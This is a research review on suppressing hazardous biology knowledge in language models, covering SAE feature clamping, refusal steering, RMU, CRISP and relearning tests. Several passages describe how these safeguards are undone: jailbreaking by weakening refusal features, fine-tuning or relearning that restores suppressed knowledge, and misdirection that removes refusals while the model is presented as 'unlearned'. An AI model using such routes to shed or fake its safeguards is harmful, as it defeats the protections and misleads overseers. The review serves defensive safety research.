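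Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. Llama's mathematics performance collapsed suddenly in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, which is an extreme example of sensitivity to steering strength. Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses, and that researchers should put more effort into predicting and controlling what a model outputs.

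### Refusal training and classifiers

Instead of amplifying a refusal feature, a developer can give the model more refusal training or add a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers. Phi-3 Mini had already received refusal training, and without steering it refused 90.5% of XSTest's straightforward harmful requests but only 58% of Wild Guard's, which include disguised ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether further training on disguised requests would have closed this gap with fewer drawbacks than steering.

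The steering system clamped feature 22373 to 12 only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. The classifier was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights that the makers of Wild Guard had fine-tuned to recognise such prompts.

| Steering | Harmful refused, Wild Guard | Harmless refused, Wild Guard | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Always | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
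| Only on flagged prompts | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

This is by far the best trade-off in the paper, but it is mostly due to the classifier. A developer who has one could block every flagged prompt, which would stop at least as many harmful requests because the steered model still answers some flagged prompts. Blocking might also reject a few more harmless prompts. The classifier probably has an advantage on Wild Guard because both come from the same makers. Jailbreaks can also fool classifiers, just as they fool chat models. Steering could be more useful for borderline prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest applying it when the classifier is uncertain, so that the model becomes more cautious without an outright block, but they did not test this.

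O'Brien and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand and reduce the loss of general ability before the method is practical. Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic about SAEs, but they call feature steering "controlled damage". They consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can help test whether a feature's label is right.

Strengthening a model's refusals, by any method, doesn't remove the knowledge it declines to share. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke the same model, Phi-3 Mini, by weakening its refusal features. They argue that feature steering creates no new threat, because anyone who can do this to an open-weight model could also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Clamping features for a hazardous subject such as biology targets the knowledge more directly than clamping a general refusal feature.

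## Clamping biology features to suppress hazardous knowledge

Clamping a feature that tracks viruses or natural selection should mostly affect answers about biology, so it might suppress hazardous knowledge with less damage elsewhere than clamping a refusal feature, which acts on every subject. Farrell and colleagues tried this on two small Gemma chat models. Clamping made the models fail many questions they had reliably answered before, but it was unclear whether it had blocked particular knowledge or only disrupted the models whenever biology came up. Later researchers mostly changed when the clamp applies.

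### What WMDP-Bio measures

All of these researchers tested their clamps on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge instead. Li and colleagues also removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive.

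A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many facts but be unable to combine them into a workable plan. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 of the removed questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in, but the unlearning method changed the models' weights rather than clamping features. The clamping experiments below used only the public questions, so it is not known whether their effects carry over to more sensitive ones.

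WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice format is a weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models all picked the correct answer to 405 of the questions from the answer choices alone. A model trained without any safeguards scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the other 868. A drop in score can therefore partly reflect a model getting worse at taking tests rather than losing biological knowledge.

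### Selecting questions and features

The older of Farrell and colleagues' two models, gemma-2b-it, answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 44%. Some of these answers must have been guesses, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answer choices. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that the same filter leaves 522 questions for the newer gemma-2-2b-it.

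The filter removes questions that the model gets right by lucky guessing or by favoring a particular letter, since a model that always answers "C" is right in exactly 6 of the 24 orders. It does not remove every shortcut. For 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it chose the correct answer in all 24 orders even when the prompt left out the question.

To find biology features, Farrell and colleagues ran the model on two collections of text. The forget set contained papers related to biological weapons, and the retain set contained Wikipedia articles. For each SAE feature they calculated

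p_forget = share of forget-set tokens on which the feature is active

p_retain = share of retain-set tokens on which the feature is active.

They discarded features with p_retain above a threshold such as 0.01, ranked the rest by p_forget and took the top N. At 0.01, a feature active on 6% of forget-set tokens and 0.3% of Wikipedia tokens would stay in the ranking, but one active on 20% and 4% would be discarded because clamping it would affect too much ordinary text. However, most Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with biology, so this threshold does little to exclude features for harmless biology.

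For gemma-2b-it, they also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the margin between right and wrong answers, then dropping those that hurt performance on unrelated questions. This caused slightly fewer side effects, but because it uses the test questions to choose features, those features may work only on those questions.

### One feature and one question

Feature 9163, in the ninth of gemma-2b-it's 18 layers, responds to text about evolution, mutation, fitness and adaptation. Its activation peaked at 10.9 on WMDP-Bio questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. When Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, it was active mainly on the text of the correct answer, A.

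Setting the feature to zero changed nothing, and the model still gave A a probability above 99%. Clamping it to −5 had very little effect. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and at around −20 the model gave C more than 99%. Up to that point, the model's prediction error on ordinary text barely rose. Stronger clamps left the answer at C and increased the error, but it remained small.

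The clamping formula, applied only where the feature is active, helps explain why the clamp value has to be negative. At a token where z = 3, ablation moves the activation 3 units along the feature's direction, while a clamp of −20 moves it 23. If z = 0.5, the distances are 0.5 and 20.5. A strongly negative clamp is therefore close to a fixed push against the feature's direction wherever the subject comes up. Ablation failed, which suggests either that the model did not need this feature to answer the question or that the same information was available elsewhere in the activation.

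The part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture could hold a lot of hazardous knowledge, and clamping leaves that part unchanged. When Farrell and colleagues replaced gemma-2-2b-it's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the loss on web text rose by 0.89, which means the model gave the actual next token only about 40% of its former probability on average.

Clamping feature 9163 made the model answer the bat question wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, leaving its accuracy no better than guessing. With other features and questions, the number of orders in which the model's answer changed ranged from 2 to 24, so testing only one order could greatly overstate or understate the effect.

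In this example, the clamp replaced a confident true answer with a confident false one rather than making the model uncertain. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, after which a model should guess, and replacing it with other information, after which the model should be consistently wrong. They leave open which is preferable. The difference matters to users because a student who asked a harmless question would get a false answer with no sign that the developer had restricted the subject.

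### Suppressing knowledge or disrupting the model

Farrell and colleagues also clamped random features that were active on the bat question. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only the biology features changed the answer without large side effects.

Farrell and colleagues used a stricter control to test whether the direction of the change to the model's activations matters. Whenever a biology feature was active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. If any large change at the right moment is enough to make the model fail, clamping random features should work as well as clamping the biology ones.

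In gemma-2-2b-it, random directions were much worse than the biology directions at lowering the WMDP-Bio score, and they did more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In gemma-2b-it, random directions lowered the score just as well. The clamp in gemma-2b-it therefore seems to have worked by recognising biology and then disrupting whatever the model computed next. In gemma-2-2b-it, the biology directions themselves contributed to the effect.

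The reason for the difference is unclear because the experiments differed in more than the model. The features for gemma-2b-it came from layer 9, and Farrell and colleagues had chosen them because they caused no errors on unrelated questions. The features for gemma-2-2b-it came from layer 3 and were the ten that activated most often on the forget set. The two experiments also used SAEs from different sources.

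Even the result in the newer model does not show that the clamp suppresses specific knowledge. Pushing against a biology direction could disrupt all reasoning about biology more than a random push does. Telling these explanations apart would require harmless biology questions, such as how cells divide, but Farrell and colleagues measured side effects on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. They claim only that clamping a single feature can have minimal side effects outside biology.

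Farrell and colleagues also compared clamping in gemma-2-2b-it with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the weights. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at several strengths and tried a range of settings for RMU. At similar WMDP-Bio scores, clamping caused more errors on the unrelated questions than RMU did but raised the loss on web text less. The errors probably matter more to users. They concluded that clamping would need a large change in either the SAEs or the intervention to succeed.

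### Raising the threshold

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, changed both the choice of features and the condition for clamping. They compared the hazardous papers with ordinary biology papers instead of Wikipedia and kept only features that were very rare in the ordinary papers. This should better preserve harmless biology knowledge. They used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, with features from layer 7.

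Their method "Clamp Prime" works like Farrell and colleagues' clamp, but it applies only when a feature exceeds a small threshold, rather than zero. The best version clamps five features to −300. They justify the threshold by saying features are rarely exactly zero, which is odd for an SAE, since its training is meant to keep most features off. "Refusal Clamp" monitors ten biology-related features without changing them. If any exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature to −500. An automatic labelling system had linked that feature to refusal.

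| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | Selected MMLU subjects (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

These figures cover all the questions, including ones the model might guess. To allow for guessing, Khoriaty and colleagues calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that remains,

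R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25),

with R limited to values between about 0 and 1. The combined score is R_MMLU × (1 − R_WMDP). RMU, for example, left 0.065/0.336 = 0.19 of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio and all of it on MMLU, which gives 0.81.

Refusal Clamp scored highest by a small margin, but it reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU by about 12%, while RMU did not reduce it at all. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much general ability a developer is willing to give up. The comparison also slightly favours the clamps because, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge, they gave their own method examples of harmless biology to preserve, while RMU had only Wikipedia text.

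The name "Refusal Clamp" is also misleading. If the feature's label is right, a value of −500 should push the model away from refusing, whereas the experiments in the previous section amplified refusal features. The multiple-choice test would not detect a refusal anyway, since it only compares the probabilities of the four answers. The clamp more likely lowers the score by disrupting the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with an optimised string of characters on one biology question, it wrote gibberish. They regard the attack's failure as only weak evidence of robustness, because the same attack failed against RMU, which stronger attacks have broken.

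The labels of the ten monitored features suggest that the clamp would also affect harmless conversations. One feature relates to mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic and another to health and safety rules in public spaces. A question about either subject might trigger the clamp.

### Classifying the whole prompt

A single word such as "virus" can activate a biology feature in a question about history. Muhamed and colleagues therefore look at the whole prompt before deciding whether to clamp anything. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates

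ρ = (tokens on which at least one selected feature is active) / (all tokens).

If ρ exceeds a threshold τ, the method clamps every selected feature to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where the feature was off. Otherwise it changes nothing. Muhamed and colleagues set τ to the 95th percentile of ρ over many passages of ordinary text, so about 5% of those passages would trigger the clamp.

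Suppose τ is 0.2. If the features are active on 6 tokens of a 60-token question about a historical epidemic, ρ is 0.1 and the model answers normally. If they are active on 21 tokens of a technical question of the same length, ρ is 0.35, which triggers the clamp. Farrell and colleagues' method would have edited the 6 tokens in the first question and left the other 39 tokens in the second unedited.

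Muhamed and colleagues also select features differently. They score each feature by its average squared activation, which, unlike a count of active tokens, gives more weight to features that respond strongly. They keep the features in the top 5% by the ratio of their score on hazardous text to their score on ordinary text, then choose those that respond most strongly to hazardous text.

The table shows their results for gemma-2-2b-it. The first two columns give percentages of the 522 WMDP-Bio questions and 305 MMLU questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders. The last column gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

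| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The guardrails brought the model's WMDP-Bio score close to the 25% expected from guessing, with only about two errors on the 305 MMLU questions. For each method, the table shows the setting with the lowest WMDP-Bio score among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. The other methods could suppress more biology knowledge at settings that reduced MMLU accuracy further.

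Most of the improvement comes from checking the prompt first. Permanent clamps stronger than −100 also suppressed the WMDP-Bio answers but lowered MMLU accuracy. With the check, Muhamed and colleagues could use clamps of up to −500 without this loss. The new way of selecting features lowered the WMDP-Bio score by a further 8% on average. The results also depended fairly little on the exact strength of the clamp, whereas the refusal clamp in Llama failed abruptly.

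But these MMLU questions again come from history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A question about geography is fairly easy to distinguish from one about virology. A guardrail that blocked all biology would do just as well on this test, even though a medical student could not use the model to study biology.

Muhamed and colleagues searched a public list of SAE feature descriptions for the word "Biology" and took the 20 most relevant features, without using any example texts. With a suitable τ, this suppressed WMDP-Bio answers better than RMU or Farrell and colleagues' method, even though the search had not mentioned anything hazardous. Someone could therefore restrict almost any subject with a keyword and a list of features. Muhamed and colleagues warn that people could use the method to censor information, and Khoriaty and colleagues give a similar warning about unlearning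 in general.

A test on another subject gives better evidence of precision. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to suppress what it had learned from them while keeping its knowledge of a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. Its score on the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. The check can therefore separate closely related texts in at least one case, but these two sources also differ in style, and hazardous and harmless biology papers may not.

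### Using features only for detection

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, which replaces clamping with a linear classifier trained on how often and how strongly SAE features are active while the model writes. If the classifier detects a restricted subject, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". ARIA leaves all other answers unchanged, so all the collateral damage comes from false alarms.

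The tests of ARIA used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, not the biology part. Accuracy fell from about 32% to zero in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. The zero means only that the models gave no answers to score, so it doesn't show better suppression than the 25%, or chance, that other methods aim for. Both models started only seven or eight points above chance, so there was little knowledge to suppress.

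Some of the classifier's false alarms came from a feature that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the training examples about cybersecurity, so the classifier had learned to rely on them as well as on the subject. Researchers could trace this mistake because the classifier uses SAE features, most of which have a recognisable meaning. The same mistake might have gone unnoticed in a black-box classifier.

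Replacing the answer with "I don't know" avoids the gibberish and confident falsehoods that clamping can produce, but it is misleading when the model does know. A message that the subject is restricted would be more accurate.

### Hosted services and released weights

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (June 2026), a stress test, found that nearly all the answers suppressed by a biology clamp could still be recovered while the clamp stayed in place. A clamp is therefore best understood as access control, so it is useful mainly on hosted services.

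The provider can apply the clamp to some accounts and not others. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, suggest giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the unrestricted one. This requires two versions of the model if the unlearning method changes the weights, but with a clamp both groups can use the same weights, and the provider can change which features are clamped without retraining.

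Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which attackers could exploit. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by training gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP-Bio test questions for ten rounds. When they applied the guardrails after fine-tuning, accuracy rose only slowly over the rounds. A model unlearned with RMU quickly regained its accuracy, but stayed near 25% when they added the guardrails. This was not a proper relearning test, because the training data contained the answers, but it does show that the guardrails can suppress answers a customer has just taught the model, at least for a while.

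As with the refusal clamp, a provider that can detect hazardous prompts could just block them. The guardrails and ARIA both depend on a classifier, but their main tests compare them with unlearning methods rather than with an ordinary classifier that rejects flagged prompts. Reading SAE features may take less compute than running a separate model, since the main model computes the activations anyway, and Li, Duan and colleagues measured almost no extra time or memory for ARIA. But this is an advantage of the detector, and none of these experiments shows that clamping the features afterwards is better than refusing to answer. The experiments also used models with at most about 2 billion weights, far smaller than the ones developers worry about.

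Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the clamp. For this reason, Khoriaty and colleagues, who stored each intervention in a separate file of about four kilobytes, say the method requires closed weights. Farrell and colleagues suggest extending their approach to change the weights directly. CRISP, a later method based on SAE features, does this.

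## Writing the suppression of hazardous knowledge into the weights

A clamp gives no protection once the weights are public, so some methods build the suppression into the weights. The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model to produce useless activations on hazardous text. CRISP trains a model to keep chosen SAE features inactive. Both greatly lower scores on WMDP, but a little further training restores much of the knowledge that RMU suppressed.

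### Misdirecting the activations

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the WMDP benchmark. It needs a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. The method draws a random direction u, of length 1, and keeps it fixed. It then trains a few of the model's layers to minimise

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h − cu‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of the retain set.

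Here h is the activation of the model being trained, and h₀ is the original model's activation on the same token. c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly training preserves the original activations on ordinary text.

Suppose cu = (0, 6). An activation of (3, 1) on a virology paper adds 9 + 25 = 34 to the loss, and training pulls it towards (0, 6) whatever the paper contains. On ordinary text, an activation that drifts from (2, 2) to (2.1, 2) adds 0.01 before weighting. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used a weight of α = 1,200 in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, which increases the drift's contribution to the loss to 12.

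Every hazardous token has the same target, so later layers have less information with which to tell one virus from another. The direction has no meaning of its own. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given concept's direction lies between −ε and ε with a probability of at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, show. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, this is 98.8%. They also tested whether the direction has to stay fixed, using a close relative of RMU on the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr-7B. With one fixed direction, the average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new direction at every training step it fell only to 53.1%, because the pushes cancelled out.

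RMU acts on the whole activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this approach for ignoring which features an activation contains, since hazardous and harmless knowledge can overlap in the same activation. Khoriaty and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the changed weights what the model has unlearned.

### Choosing what to suppress

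*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to make the change to the weights more selective. For biology, the target texts are abstracts on expert-level virology and the retain texts are abstracts on general biology. CRISP counts the tokens on which each feature is active in each collection and keeps the features whose target count exceeds their retain count by the most. It then adds up each remaining feature's activations in each collection and drops the features whose ratio of target total to retain total is too low. For example, a feature that is active on 900 target tokens and 200 retain tokens has a difference of 700. If its activations add up to 3,600 on the target texts and 300 on the retain texts, its ratio is 12.

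The model then trains on

L = αL_unlearn + βL_retain + γL_coherence

L_unlearn = average of (a + λm) over the target tokens and chosen features.

Here, a is the activation of a chosen feature, and m is the average activation of all features on that token. The retain term uses the same kind of squared distance as RMU. The coherence term applies this distance to the final layer on 20 sentences about the subject, so that the model can still write sensibly about it. CRISP trains a LoRA adapter, which developers can merge into the weights. The finished model runs without the SAE.

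Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, for which other researchers had already published SAEs. They tried 200 settings for each method and compared the best ones on held-out questions. The first three columns below are percentages of correct answers. The last is a rating of how well the models wrote about biology, including harmless topics such as genetics.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
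|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| with RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| with CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| with RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| with CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP's clearest advantage over RMU is in harmless biology, where Llama lost nine points with RMU and less than three with CRISP. The early clamping experiments lacked this comparison. Ashuach and colleagues also report an overall score, combining five measures, on which CRISP beat RMU and a third method, ELM, by 5 to 34 points in the biology tests. In the cybersecurity tests, CRISP beat the better of the two by only three to four points.

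CRISP's results on fluency are less convincing. Asked to continue "Viral replication requires host cells", the Llama model trained with RMU wrote "and the virus the is being played in is is being in", while CRISP's version wrote normal sentences about viral proteins. But on average, CRISP lowered Llama's fluency by more than a third. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the sentences for the coherence term, helped write the test prompts and graded the answers. Using the same model for all three may have favoured CRISP over RMU, which has no coherence term.

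CRISP does not rely on feature labels, which can be incomplete. A public database links one of the features it selected in Gemma to flowers and another to financial crises, but the first also responds to text about viral replication and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism.

Training could also lower the SAE's readings by moving the information into parts of the activation that the SAE does not capture. Ashuach and colleagues say that information may remain in the model and leave the question of resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. Ren and colleagues classify both RMU and earlier methods based on SAE features as suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

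### Effects on neighbouring knowledge

Ataee and Triantafillou's evaluation method, TRIAGE, uses three sets of text to measure damage to closely related subjects. The target set covers the knowledge to suppress, the neighbouring set covers knowledge from the same field that the model should keep, and the general set comes from Wikipedia.

For every weight θ_i that training can change, TRIAGE calculates how sensitive the model's prediction error L is to that weight:

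F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)² over a set of text.

It then compares these values before and after unlearning:

shift = 100% × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖.

The adjacency gap is the shift on target text minus the shift on neighbouring text. A well-aimed method should have a large positive gap. The shift measures how much the model has changed on a set of text, which may not match how much knowledge it has lost.

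Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The table gives shifts for five of the methods in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Adaptive RMU is a later variant of RMU, NPO is a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and DPO is a form of preference training.

| Method | Target text | Neighbouring text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
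| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |

Of the 12 methods, only RMU both changed the model noticeably and had a positive adjacency gap, of about one percentage point. It barely affected general text but affected neighbouring text nearly as much as the target. DPO would look even more precise than RMU in a test that used only general text, but it affected neighbouring text more than twice as much as the target. Gradient ascent changed general text the most, and three other methods hardly changed anything.

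The small gap between RMU's shifts on target and neighbouring text is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (6.7% to 7.4% for target text and 4.9% to 7.2% for neighbouring text). The target shift is probably larger, since on biology alone it stayed slightly larger at all three sample sizes that Ataee and Triantafillou tried.

The shifts also predict test scores poorly. Across the 12 methods, the adjacency gap had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in accuracy. On 310 questions about virology and college biology, Llama gave 188 correct answers after RMU, slightly fewer than the 199 it gave after a method that had left it almost unchanged. The difference was much larger on 100 questions about computer security, with 58 correct answers after RMU and 82 after the other method.

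The results do not carry over well between models. In Zephyr-7B, RMU affected neighbouring text at least as much as the target. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, whose WMDP-Bio score was 81.5% before and 83.0% after. Most other methods also failed on that model, perhaps because the settings were too weak for its size.

### What comes back after further training

Ataee and Triantafillou also ran a relearning test on the Llama models. The original model had scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on general questions.

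| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | General questions after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Among the methods that left the model working, those with the lowest scores on hazardous knowledge before relearning tended to show the largest rises afterward. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the score rose by 30 points after Adaptive RMU and 27 after RMU, but by only 6 after DPO. Relearning brought the biology score back to within about a point of the original for all four methods, so the lowest scores almost necessarily rose the most. Ranking these methods by their scores before relearning is therefore not a useful guide to how well they protect an open-weight model.

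After gradient ascent, the model recovered none of the suppressed knowledge because the method had damaged it so badly that it scored near chance even on general questions. A small recovery is evidence of robust unlearning only if the model can still answer general questions.

The relearning text came from the hazardous collection, so some of the rise may be new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test that used separate facts for relearning and for the final questions. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the test's biology questions from 64.0% to 26.7%, and relearning raised it to 49.8%, a smaller but still large recovery.

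Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which further training on unrelated, harmless tasks partly reversed unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a similar effect from quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that a model fits on smaller hardware. People who download open models routinely train them further and quantise them.

### Making suppression harder to reverse

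Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the directions in which unlearning changes the activations. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their approximate theory gives the share recovered along direction k as

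1 − exp(−κσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of relearning and κ is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 21% along a direction with a tenth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activation before calculating the forget loss. For RMU, the term becomes

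L_forget = average of ‖P(h) − cu‖²,

where P removes the average activation's direction and the strongest few directions of variation. Training then works mainly on what remains. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. They also tried both with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLPs to produce outputs perpendicular to their original ones on hazardous text.

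The table gives percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, with the biology questions before and after relearning.

| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
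| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With the best combination, the model regained only 3.6 points and stayed close to chance, with almost no loss on MMLU. This is a large improvement over RMU, but MCU accounts for only part of it. Adding MCU alone to RMU reduced the recovery from 23.1 points to 20.7. With MLP Breaking, CIR had already reduced the recovery from 28.9 points to 7.6 before MCU was added. MCU made a bigger difference on cybersecurity questions, where it reduced the recovery from 17.0 points to 5.7. Some of the 17.0 points were a return to chance, since the model had started below it, at 20.2%.

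MCU's performance also depends on which directions it removes and how many. When Xiao and colleagues left the average direction in place, the biology score after relearning was 35.4%, worse than without MCU. Removing between 4 and 32 directions worked well, but removing only two gave 36.7%. RMU is also sensitive to its set-up. In these tests it lowered Llama's MMLU score by nearly 20 points, compared with about two points in the tests of CRISP and TRIAGE.

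The method also reduced recovery in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. Xiao and colleagues did not test it against jailbreak prompts or quantisation. Their formula suggests that enough relearning would eventually reverse the change along every direction. They argue that the signal along minor directions would average out, but their theory treats training as approximately linear. The tests therefore support the claim that the method resists a limited amount of relearning in models of 8 to 9 billion weights, but do not establish that it removes the knowledge.

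### Aiming misdirection at a concept

Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's meaningless direction with one that tracks a concept. They trained a probe to separate, for example, true answers from false ones and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as a direction v. Unlearning then moves activations on hazardous text towards one of two targets:

h₀ + cv, which adds the concept

h₀ − c(h₀·v)v, which removes it when c = 1.

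The retain term is the same as in RMU. Both versions lowered WMDP scores and changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions. The table gives percentages. Truthfulness is the share of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly.

| Model and behaviour | Original | Concept added | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | 39.0 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Mistral-7B, truthfulness | 28.2 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
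| Llama 3 8B, harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 100 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful requests refused | 98.1 | – | 1.9 |

Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2% when training added the truth direction and to 32.9% when training removed it. A developer who looked only at that score would consider both versions successful, although one answers misconception questions better than the original model and the other much worse. The measured improvement on misconception questions may be slightly too high because the researchers used half of the TruthfulQA questions to find the direction, and the multiple-choice test may include some of them. The changes in refusal are too large for such an overlap to explain.

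The retain set was Wikipedia text, which evidently did not protect the models' responses to ordinary instructions. Even a random direction can have side effects. In one test, Mistral-7B had to classify positive reviews as positive or negative. It gave a valid answer every time before unlearning, but after unlearning with a random direction, it gave no valid answer for 93% of the reviews.

Adding a concept can also seem to teach a skill. When the added direction came from prompts with five worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics without examples rose from 10.1% to 47.2%. The original model already scored 81.8% with such examples in its prompt, so the unlearned model was probably using an existing ability more readily. The unlearned model also lost 13 points on MMLU, and its WMDP score fell only from 64.4% to 41.6%.

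Someone unlearning hazardous knowledge could therefore also use misdirection to make the model less truthful or remove its refusals, then publish it as unlearned for safety. General exams may reveal some of these changes, since Llama's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.1% when training removed refusal. But the version that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5%, so a multiple-choice exam would not have revealed the problem. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept before release. They also acknowledge that their method may only mask the hazardous knowledge.

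### Leaving the text out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid much of this problem by first removing hazardous text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dual-use biology text. Their models kept their general abilities, scored low on the biology proxy and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but these models resisted relearning far more than RMU did in either of its tests, probably because further training has much less to recover when a model never learned the material.

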